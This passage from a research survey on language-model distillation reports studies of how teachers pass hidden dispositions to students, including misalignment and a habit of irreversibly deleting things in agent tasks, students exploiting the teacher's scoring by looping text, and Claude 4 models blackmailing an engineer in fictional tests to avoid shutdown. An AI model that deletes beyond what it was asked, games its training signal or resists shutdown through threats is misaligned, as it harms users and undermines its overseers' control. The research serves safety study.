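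Xie and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with training on a teacher's text. They used reinforcement learning to train specialists from a shared starting model, then transferred the specialists' skills into a fresh copy of that model in four ways: supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' successful attempts, matching the specialists' full probabilities on the same text, full on-policy distillation, and a hybrid in which the student wrote responses but always continued from a specialist's recorded history.

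The comparison covered four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. One set of tasks mixed mathematics, instruction following and database queries, and the other had three multi-turn agent tasks. With Qwen3-8B, every method recovered between 97% and 99% of the specialists' improvement over the starting model. For each of the four models, the best and worst methods differed by at most 4.6 percentage points, and no method was consistently ahead. But on-policy distillation of Qwen3-8B took 383 GPU hours on the mixed tasks and 416 on the agent tasks, while supervised fine-tuning took 26 and 18. These figures exclude the one-off compute used to generate the specialists' text.

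Fine-tuning did this well partly because the experimenters tuned it separately. Its best learning rates were about five times those for on-policy training, so a shared setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Fine-tuning also benefited more from discarding the specialists' failed attempts, which raised its share of the improvement recovered by about 7 points, compared with at most 1.6 points for the two methods in which the student writes.

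Xie and colleagues then repeated four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had beaten fine-tuning by 5.5 to 34.3 points. With better tuning and only successful teacher attempts, on-policy distillation still led in all four, but by only 0.1 to 2.8 points. Tuning doesn't explain all of the change, because in the comparison with the largest gap, fine-tuning had scored 28.8 in the original study but 65.7 when they first reproduced it, before they had improved anything. In three of the four comparisons, they also chose settings using the same tests on which they reported results, which may have inflated both methods' scores.

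The main experiment suits fine-tuning well because the specialists began as copies of the student. The student can therefore represent what each specialist learned, and the specialists' text is probably close to its own.

### A teacher reading text it would not write

DAgger relies on a teacher that can choose the right action wherever the student ends up. A language model given half a muddled solution may not be able to continue it correctly. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem *reversed exposure bias* in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They compared two large teachers' predictions when continuing the teachers' own text with their predictions when continuing text by a 4-billion-parameter student. The difference grew as the text got longer.

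This shows that the teachers' predictions changed, but not necessarily that they got worse, because different texts call for different continuations. The same experimenters found that the teachers gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. This must be true on average, because the average score is minus a KL divergence and so cannot be above zero.

In one remedy, the student writes until the teacher rates a step as too improbable. The program then goes back to the step where the teacher's rating dropped most sharply, and the teacher writes a better continuation from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake, followed by the correction, so the student also learns how to recover. This improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

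A few unusual tokens can also dominate an update. If a student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher one in a million, the score is −12.6, some thirty times the size of the score for "left" in the corridor. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, use the ordinary score for a token only with probability

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)},\,1\right)$$

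In the corridor, "left" would always keep its score and "straight" would keep it only 3% of the time. For the remaining tokens, the method uses forward KL over the teacher's most probable words, which shows the student what the teacher would have written instead. The method also lets the student continue from openings written by the teacher. The full method outscored plain on-policy distillation by between 3.3 points in mathematics and 6.2 points in science. When forward KL over the teacher's top words was the only objective, the student's average mathematics score fell from 41.3 to 1.4.

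In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the teacher's scores agreed with the correctness of the final answer. They counted a conflict when the average score was negative for a correct response or positive for an incorrect one. Conflicts occurred in 48.6% of responses with one pair of models and 68.2% with another.

These figures make the guidance look worse than it is. Scores are negative on average, and more than 92% of all responses scored below zero in both experiments, so most of the conflicts must have been correct responses with negative scores. A negative score does little harm if the alternatives score even lower, because the update depends on how tokens score relative to one another. A student trained only on the conflicting responses still averaged 43.4 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 26.3 before training and 44.3 after training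 on all responses.

Discarding the conflicts raised that average to 49.4. But the filter uses the correct answers, which ordinary on-policy distillation doesn't have, so some of the gain may come from this extra information.

### Collapse into text the teacher overrates

Some students have learned to score well with very bad text. In 2023, Gu and colleagues noticed that small students sometimes got high scores for repeating phrases. They reduced the problem by choosing each token from a mix of the teacher's probabilities, weighted at 20%, and the student's. Thinking Machines nevertheless calls reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behaviour.

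Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a severe case. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only had general pretraining, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition problems reached the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers reached the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The training loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run, so the problem could not be detected from it.

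Even before the student was trained, long and repetitive responses were far more common in the tenth of its responses that the teacher scored highest than among the lower-scoring ones. In a successful run with a different teacher-student pair, the highest-scoring responses were shorter and more often correct.

Repetition is easy to predict once it has begun, so a teacher can reward repetitive text that it would hardly ever write. Suppose a genuine attempt of 1,000 tokens scores an average of −0.1 per token, or −100 in total. A response that falls into a loop might lose 10 points where the loop begins and almost nothing afterwards. The student can then lower its reverse KL by looping.

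Two changes reduced the damage. Cui and colleagues excluded every response that reached the length limit from the updates. The student's average on four sets of competition problems rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though the updates now used only about a tenth of its responses. With two larger teachers, the same change added 0.5 and 2.6 points. The second change was to start from a student that had already had supervised fine-tuning, which prevented the collapse and gave an average of 16.4%. Even the collapsed student had improved on its original 1.4%, so a rising test score doesn't prove that training is going well.

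### Conditions that favour each method

On-policy distillation needs a student that already succeeds some of the time. In the two successful teacher-student pairs that Cui and colleagues studied, training made correct answers more frequent but didn't make any new problems solvable. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each of 90 competition problems, the untrained student solved 73, including every problem that the trained versions solved in 256 attempts.

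A student that rarely succeeds first needs to train on text from another source, which helps explain the off-policy phase in the Qwen3 recipe. According to Thinking Machines, fine-tuning makes new tokens possible for the student, and reverse KL can then select among them. Saved responses are a poor choice for such a student. Zhao and colleagues found that they did worse than fresh ones with a model that had only been through general pretraining. For students that could already follow instructions, however, preliminary fine-tuning on the teacher's text lowered the final results. Saved responses worked best for these students when the overlap with the teacher was low, and fresh responses justified the extra computation only when it was high.

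If the teacher and student start from the same model, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's successful attempts, when well tuned, works about as well as on-policy training and takes much less compute. The difference matters most for agents, because on-policy training also requires them to act in a live environment.

When the teacher is larger than the student, the choice depends on what the student must retain. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the three agent tasks, using specialist teachers of its own size and others with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement the student recovered and how its average score on other tasks changed.

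| Training | Specialists' parameters | Improvement recovered | Change on other tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 billion | 98.3% | −5.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7 billion | 96.8% | −2.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8 billion | 99.3% | −14.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 8 billion | 73.3% | −3.3 |

Fine-tuning transferred more of the larger specialists' skill than on-policy distillation did, but it did much more damage to the student's other abilities. It is the better choice for a student with one narrow task, while on-policy distillation is better for a general assistant.

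How the teacher was trained may matter too. *TRAIN4MERGE* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) made two kinds of teacher from the same Qwen3.5-9B model, one by supervised fine-tuning and one by reinforcement learning, and used each for on-policy distillation into another copy of the model. On phone-operation tasks, the supervised teacher succeeded 22.8% of the time and its best student 19.9%, while the reinforcement-learning teacher succeeded 23.4% of the time and its best student 24.2%. The two students differed by only 15 successes in 351 attempts, which could be due to chance. The reinforcement-learning teachers also produced better students in reasoning and in locating items on a screen, by a little under one point each. These teachers' weights had moved less from the shared starting point, so their predictions may have been easier for the student to match.

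## Whether a teacher's dispositions reach the student

A student can be much less skilled than its teacher and still pick up the teacher's preferences, even from unrelated text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the instruction, and asked it for its favourite animal. It chose owls much more often than before the fine-tuning. The news site Particle.news, in *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, reports that students mentioned owls over 60% of the time, up from about 12% normally.

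Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. It also occurred with favourite trees, and when the training data was computer code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers. One student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning, even though the experimenters had kept only correct, harmless-looking solutions. Neither they nor the language models they used as detectors could reliably find signs of the trait in the data. Some traits, such as a tendency to seek wealth, did not pass to the student. Others passed less precisely, so that a student of an owl-loving teacher might come to like other birds too. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a related trait sometimes increased more than the teacher's own.

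The effect depended on a shared base model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. A shared tokenizer was not enough, since traits did not pass from any one of the three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) to another. Later work cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) did find transfer between different models when the training prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

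### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this dependence. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. The teacher changes its weights by one small training step, *d* = −ε∇*L*, to lower some loss *L*, such as the loss on text about loving owls. The student next takes one small step to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs. Then the student's step cannot raise its own value of *L*.

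The reasoning is short if the student minimises the squared difference between the outputs. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs change with the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Jd*, so a step of size α changes the student's weights by α*JᵀJd*. To a first approximation, the change in *L* is

$$\Delta L\;\approx\;\nabla L\cdot\alpha J^{\top}Jd\;=\;-\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\;\le\;0$$

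It is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on those inputs unchanged.

A model with two weights, *u* and *v*, shows how training on numbers can pass on a teacher's liking for owls. Its score for "owl" is *u* + *v*, its score for a certain number is *u*, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises each weight by 0.1, so its owl score rises to 0.2 and its number score to 0.1. A student that copies only the number score raises *u* to 0.1, which also raises its owl score to 0.1. In a different model whose owl score is *v* − *u*, copying the same number score would lower the owl score.

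The theorem covers a much narrower case than the experiments. It assumes that teacher and student each take a single small training step, that the student matches the teacher's full output scores, and that nobody filters the data. In the language-model experiments, the students took many steps on filtered text sampled from the teacher. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the effect, and a co-author acknowledged in a discussion under the post that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results. In a test closer to the theory, a small student image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any images of digits or on the outputs that stand for them.

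The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how complex it can be. Preferences for animals passed from teacher to student best at intermediate ranks, and did not pass at all when the experimenters trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

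It is also unclear whether such students acquire a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have picked up only the concept of an owl. One reader of Cloud and colleagues' post repeated the experiment and found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1% of the time, while the original model almost never did. A better test uses two teachers with opposite attitudes to the same thing.

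### Science answers from harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) compared two teachers that differed in how readily they accepted a risk of harm to people. Both were Qwen3-32B models trained on 22 short scenarios that break off at a decision. In one scenario, a planned change carries a 2% chance of injury. The *harm-avoiding* teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the *harm-accepting* teacher learned to treat 2% as low enough. During training, the experimenters pushed each model's internal activations towards the opposite choice, so that it had to learn to resist. A control teacher learned neutral habits, such as giving distances in metres, in the same way.

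The main test was ManagerBench, in which a model runs an operation and must choose between its goal and people's safety. *Harm avoidance* is the percentage of scenarios in which it chooses safety. The original Qwen3-32B scored 50.6%, the control teacher 48.6%, the harm-accepting teacher 24.9% and the harm-avoiding teacher 56.3%. Training moved the harm-accepting teacher much further from the original than it moved the harm-avoiding teacher.

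All the teachers then answered science and reasoning questions that had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept 6,943 questions that every teacher could answer correctly, with one correct answer from each teacher. They fine-tuned three smaller models on the answers of one teacher at a time. None of these students had the same base model as any of the teachers. The table shows the students' harm avoidance as a percentage.

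| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

Tang and Yen call this effect *imprinting*. The gap between students of the two opposed teachers was 27.7 points for Qwen2.5, 23.5 for Granite and 15.2 for Ministral. Since both teachers had trained on the same scenarios about harm, a heightened awareness of harm can't explain why their students moved apart. But when Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with different random seeds, the two largest gaps were smaller, at 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite.

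Qwen2.5 gained skill along with the disposition. Its score on science questions held back from training rose from 36.5% to between 55% and 58%, depending on the teacher. Part of the change in harm avoidance was general caution, because Qwen2.5 also put the goal first less often when only property was at risk. That rate fell from 93.5% before training to 85.4% after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher.

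Two further tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The students' compliance did not vary consistently by teacher. This is weak evidence on whether students can inherit a habit of refusing, because the teachers themselves hardly differed on these tests. On HarmBench, the harm-accepting teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%.

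Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, and the effect was much weaker. The gaps were 13.6 points for Qwen2.5, 6.0 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The Mistral teachers differed by 26.8 points in harm avoidance, compared with 31.4 for the Qwen3 teachers, so the smaller difference between teachers explains little of the weaker effect, and the cause is unknown.

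### Which words carry the disposition

Suppose one teacher loves owls and another loves cats. Given the same start to a list of numbers, the first would write 418 next and the second would write 733. A token where teachers with different dispositions would make different predictions is called a *divergence token*. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, earlier researchers found that these tokens are rare in lists of numbers, and that leaving them out of training mostly stops the student from picking up the trait.

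Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens in the science answers by giving both teachers the same text up to each position and comparing their top predictions. About 2% of positions had divergence tokens. These were mostly ordinary words and punctuation, and the 40 most frequent for each teacher included nothing about harm or safety. The word "how", for example, was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the other teacher's.

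They then retrained two students with these positions left out. For comparison, they instead left out an equal number of random positions where the teachers agreed. The table shows the gap in harm avoidance, in points, between students of the opposed teachers.

| Student | Nothing left out | Random positions left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
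| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Scores on the science questions did not change significantly. The result for Granite is convincing, since its gap never fell below 16.7 points in the three ordinary runs. For Qwen2.5, a change of random seed had lowered the gap to 18.7, so the fall to 19.6 could be due to chance. In both cases the student still acquired a good part of the disposition.

Paraphrasing the answers did not remove the effect either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models paraphrase all the teachers' answers, then trained each student on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher was still the more harm-avoiding one. When Qwen2.5 did the paraphrasing, nearly two thirds of the words at divergence tokens remained divergence tokens.

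The paraphrasing model seems to have added its own disposition. Ministral was the least harm-avoiding of the three models before training. When it paraphrased the answers, Qwen2.5's harm avoidance fell by 10 to 27 points, whichever teacher had written the originals.

Diluting the data was more effective. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised Qwen2.5's harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4%, about the same as with the original teacher alone. Granite needed three quarters of its answers from the original teacher to reach that point. Safety training after distillation, using pairs of safer and less safe responses, helped less. It raised harm avoidance, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained 13 points (Qwen2.5) and 7 points (Granite) behind students of the original teacher.

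### Teachers that only grade

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores its tokens, so the student never trains on text generated by the teacher. Tang and Yen used this method with the same questions and the three Qwen3 teachers. The table shows harm avoidance as a percentage, averaged over three runs for the trained students.

| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
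|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9 | 28.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 33.4 | 39.5 | 42.5 |

The harm-accepting teacher lowered Qwen2.5's harm avoidance by about 7 points compared with the original teacher, while the harm-avoiding teacher made almost no difference. Granite became more harm-avoiding under every teacher, but the increase was not consistently larger across runs with the harm-avoiding teacher than with the original one.

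One reason may be that the harm-avoiding teacher had less to pass on, as it was only 5.7 points more harm-avoiding than the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 ended up 13 points more harm-avoiding after training on that teacher's text than after training on the original's. The original teacher's scores also didn't bring Qwen2.5 any closer to that teacher's own 50.6%. The experiment used a single, untuned training setting, so other settings might give a more even result.

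In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer when teacher and student shared a base model. They made misaligned teachers by fine-tuning ordinary models on harmful responses to one kind of request, such as medical questions. The students were copies of the same models from before this fine-tuning. Each student was trained on 240 harmless prompts, with several responses to each, using supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text, matching the teacher's full probabilities on that text, or on-policy distillation. For the first two methods, a judge model removed any teacher response that looked misaligned. The table shows the percentage of test responses that were coherent but misaligned.

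| Base model | Teacher | Fine-tuning on text | Full probabilities | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning did, even though the student wrote all the responses it was trained on. The students became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed the occasional bad response before each update, which suggests that distillation did not work by reinforcing those responses.

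A teacher can also supply its probabilities for text it didn't write, so its influence can be separated from that of the text. In one comparison, Qwen3-14B students learned from either a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring or one misaligned on sports summaries. Each teacher supplied probabilities for its own text and for the other's. Students of the medical teacher averaged 52.8% misalignment when trained on its own text and 51.7% when trained on the sports teacher's. For students of the sports teacher, the figures were 16.4% with its own text and 12.8% with the medical teacher's. Changing the text made much less difference than changing the teacher, and the pattern of misalignment across kinds of request also followed the teacher.

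Misalignment passed to the student even when no misaligned model had written the training text. A Llama student trained to match misaligned teachers' probabilities on reference solutions to a set of mathematics problems gave misaligned responses 21.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. With the teachers' own solutions, the rate was 28.0%.

The choice of prompts strongly affected how much of the teacher's disposition passed to the student. Matching the teacher's probabilities on the everyday prompts led to an average misalignment of 71.5%, but an experiment with mathematics problems reached only 31.8%, even though it used about six times as many responses. The teacher's disposition probably shows less in a worked solution. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which disposition passes and the data determine how much of it does.

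The same method could also restore alignment. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on 800 of the harmful responses that had made the students misaligned. Misaligned responses fell from 75.3% to 3.3% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen3-14B. Plain fine-tuning on the same text would have pushed the students toward misalignment. But the aligned teacher was the student's own model from before the harmful fine-tuning, so the training only had to undo a recent change. Giving an aligned disposition to a student that never had one may be much harder.

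A teacher that only judges whole responses passes on even less information. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of text and trait. Traits passed to the student through the judge's scores in some combinations, but a setup that worked for one trait or student often failed for another.

### Agents that learn to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous habit can be filtered out of an agent's training data, which consist largely of actions. To create a teacher that deleted things too readily, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as producing reports. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan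 that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive or flag for review. Its first substantive action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs.

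Some of this increase came from the teacher's shorter responses rather than a preference for deletion. The original model wrote plans of about 65 words with several steps, while the fine-tuned teacher wrote a single short command. A student that learns to choose one action straight away will sometimes choose deletion. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained one control teacher on unrelated tasks and another on the same 150 tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. They also built a second test in which the agent acted over several turns and could look things up first. The table shows the percentage of first substantive actions that were destructive.

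| Student's teacher | Single plan | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher (original model) | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Same tasks, reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| Deletion tasks | 35.5 | 24.9 |

Once the agents could investigate, both control students behaved almost like the original model, but the deleting teacher's student did not. The 20-point difference between it and the reversible-action teacher's student is the best estimate of how much of the trait itself passed from teacher to student. In the same test, the deleting teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes, compared with 11.2% for the reversible-action control. It mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete, and its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to the original model's.

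It is unclear how the student acquired the habit. In the plans that survived the filter, the deleting teacher chose milder actions than the reversible-action teacher did, so copying its visible choices should have made the student more cautious. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the pattern of missing tasks may have shown the student where the teacher would delete. But with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the student still acquired the habit.

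The evidence for transfer between model families is weaker here than in Tang and Yen's experiment. A Qwen2.5 student of the Llama teacher chose a destructive action 25.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.2% before training, but in one of the three runs the rate fell to 3.6%.

### Why a preference may pass more easily than a skill

A student can usually make either choice in a ManagerBench scenario before training, so training only has to make one more likely. A simple change inside the network may be enough. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes work in which adding one fixed list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to a model's activations had about the same effect as instructing the teacher to have a trait. The student learned a similar vector during fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the student picks up the trait through many small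 updates that add up along one direction. Tang and Yen found something similar when they shifted the weights of a harm-avoiding student step by step towards those of a harm-accepting one. Its choices became steadily more harmful, while a random shift of the same size had no comparable effect.

A new skill requires many changes that work together. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. This took 50,000 examples. A student with the same base model was then trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed. The predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

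The teacher scored 0.92. A student trained to match the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens scored 0.38, so it learned some of the teacher's skill. A student trained only on the sampled text scored 0.00, but it always answered in the required format of four whole numbers, which the original model produced in only 0.1% of its answers. This student had acquired the teacher's habit of using the format without the ability to answer correctly.

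Sampled text worked better for a skill that the student already had in a weak form. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. Sampled text may therefore be better at strengthening what a student can already do than at building something new, and most dispositions need only strengthening.

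Tests of skill and tests of preference count errors differently, which probably adds to the contrast. If a problem takes 100 steps and each must be right, a teacher that gets 99.9% of steps right solves about 90% of such problems, while a student that gets 99% right solves about 37%. A test of preference often depends on a single choice, so if the student moves ten points towards its teacher, its score changes by ten points. An imperfect copy of the teacher can therefore show its disposition without matching its skill.

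Dispositions don't pass completely either. Askin and colleagues' students remained less misaligned than their teachers on average. Skill can also pass when it is visible in the training text, as it did in Tang and Yen's experiment. Dispositions are unusual mainly because they can pass through text where nobody can see them.

### What constructed teachers show about ordinary ones

The experimenters gave their teachers strong, simple traits to make the effects easy to measure. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues regard the traits' simplicity as a limitation. An aligned model's disposition is more conditional. The model should help with most requests but refuse some, and accept damage to a pump but not injury to a worker.

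The evidence on conditional traits is mixed. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit this behaviour, though the teacher had only partly learned it. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's names.

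Another limitation is that Tang and Yen, Askin and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Dubiński and colleagues all trained their students with LoRA. The animal preferences that Nief and colleagues studied disappeared when they trained all the weights. Nobody in the four LoRA studies checked whether harm avoidance, misalignment or a habit of deleting would also disappear.

Comparisons between opposed teachers also measure only how much of the difference between the teachers reaches their students. They don't show how much of an aligned teacher's overall disposition reaches its student. Tang and Yen's unmodified teachers provide some direct evidence. Training on text from the original Qwen3-32B, which scored 50.6% on harm avoidance, raised the scores of all three students. Training on text from the original Mistral model, which scored 36.8%, raised Granite's score from 24.1% to 31.0% but lowered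 Qwen2.5's from 35.3% to 26.6%, further from the teacher's.

Refusal rates changed just as unevenly. The original Qwen3-32B complied with 4.5% of HarmBench requests. After training on its correct science answers, Qwen2.5's compliance rose from 12.5% to 21.0%, while Ministral's fell from 39.0% to 32.0%. Training also changed these students' skill and style, so comparing them before and after can't isolate the effect of the teacher's disposition. But Qwen2.5 learned to avoid harm more often as a manager while complying with more harmful requests, so one part of a teacher's aligned behaviour can reach a student without the rest.

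## Where aligned behaviour fails to carry over or to last

Most distillation data consist of tasks such as mathematics, coding and office work. An aligned teacher would help with all of them, so its answers contain no refusals for a student to copy. Imprinting can still pass on some of the teacher's caution, but the student may become less safe in situations the data don't cover. Even when developers train a student directly on good behaviour, it may behave well only in situations like those in its training, or lose the behaviour during later training.

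### Training data without refusals

Passive agents in the tandem experiments made errors on actions that were rare in their data, and a student trained only on harmless tasks similarly lacks data on harmful requests. Its training loss doesn't depend on how it would answer a request for help with a poisoning, but every update changes weights that also affect that answer. The student can therefore lose refusals it learned earlier, and if it never learned to refuse, the data contain no refusals to learn from.

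*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The instruction-tuned models gave no harmful response to 80% of adversarial harmful requests, compared with 20% for versions distilled from stronger reasoning models. Models trained another way, by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, had the opposite problem. They refused 82.7% of short, harmless questions about right and wrong, while the instruction-tuned models refused 0.5%.

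These figures don't compare students with their teachers. Part of the 60-point gap could also come from students that had never learned to refuse before distillation, since developers sometimes distil into a model that has had only general pretraining.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* and found that those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were consistently less safe than the models they were built on. Reasoning itself can't be the cause, because the three safest models in the test were all reasoning models. However, the scoring method put distilled models at a disadvantage. It counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, and a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can fail only in its answer.

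Results also vary between students. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. They generally refused fewer risky questions afterwards, but some improved, perhaps because distillation helped them understand Chinese. Some also gave fewer harmful answers, while two Qwen2.5 models gave more.

Students may lose some aligned behaviour through ordinary forgetting. In *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on reasoning written by larger ones. Their method, which tunes the student more slowly and leaves easily predicted tokens out of the training loss, preserved safety while improving reasoning about as much as existing methods did. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*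 (2026) reports that distillation on harmless instructions weakened students' safety, and that the prompt template (the fixed text placed around each request) could make the damage worse.

Adding a teacher's safe answers to the training data doesn't always make students safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to protect students against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Only 3.1% of them worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, yet training on its responses made students less safe. The paper suggests that distillation magnified the teacher's small flaws, but forgetting could have had the same effect.

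A teacher's reasoning can also make a student less safe, even when the teacher's answers are safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that distilled reasoning sometimes wavers over whether to fulfil a harmful request. This wavering is hard to detect with safety filters because the text isn't harmful in itself, but training on it can lead a student to give unsafe answers.

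Students do better when they practise on dangerous requests and a teacher grades the answers they write. In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write requests that violated a safety policy, and kept the requests where the policy most changed the student's behaviour. They then trained the student with on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher was a copy of the student and only the teacher could see the safety policy. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with attack success averaged over four tests.

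| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered | Average on general skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8 |
| Original with the policy in its prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuned on another model's safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0 |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6 |

The second row is effectively the teacher, so the student became safer than the model that graded it. Both resisted almost all plain harmful requests, but the student did better on adversarial prompts, where a policy in the prompt gave weaker protection. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with two other models. The students refused some harmless requests that the original models would have answered, but fewer than the fine-tuned students did.

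### Examples that teach a narrow habit

A model with plenty of practice at refusing may still misbehave when the setting changes. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the tests the models acted as agents with tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats made behaviour in the tests improve somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests in those chats.

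The researchers also wrote scenarios resembling the tests and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be honest and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The model still made the right choice in every transcript, but it explained the ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these sets lowered misbehaviour to about 3%, and a set almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

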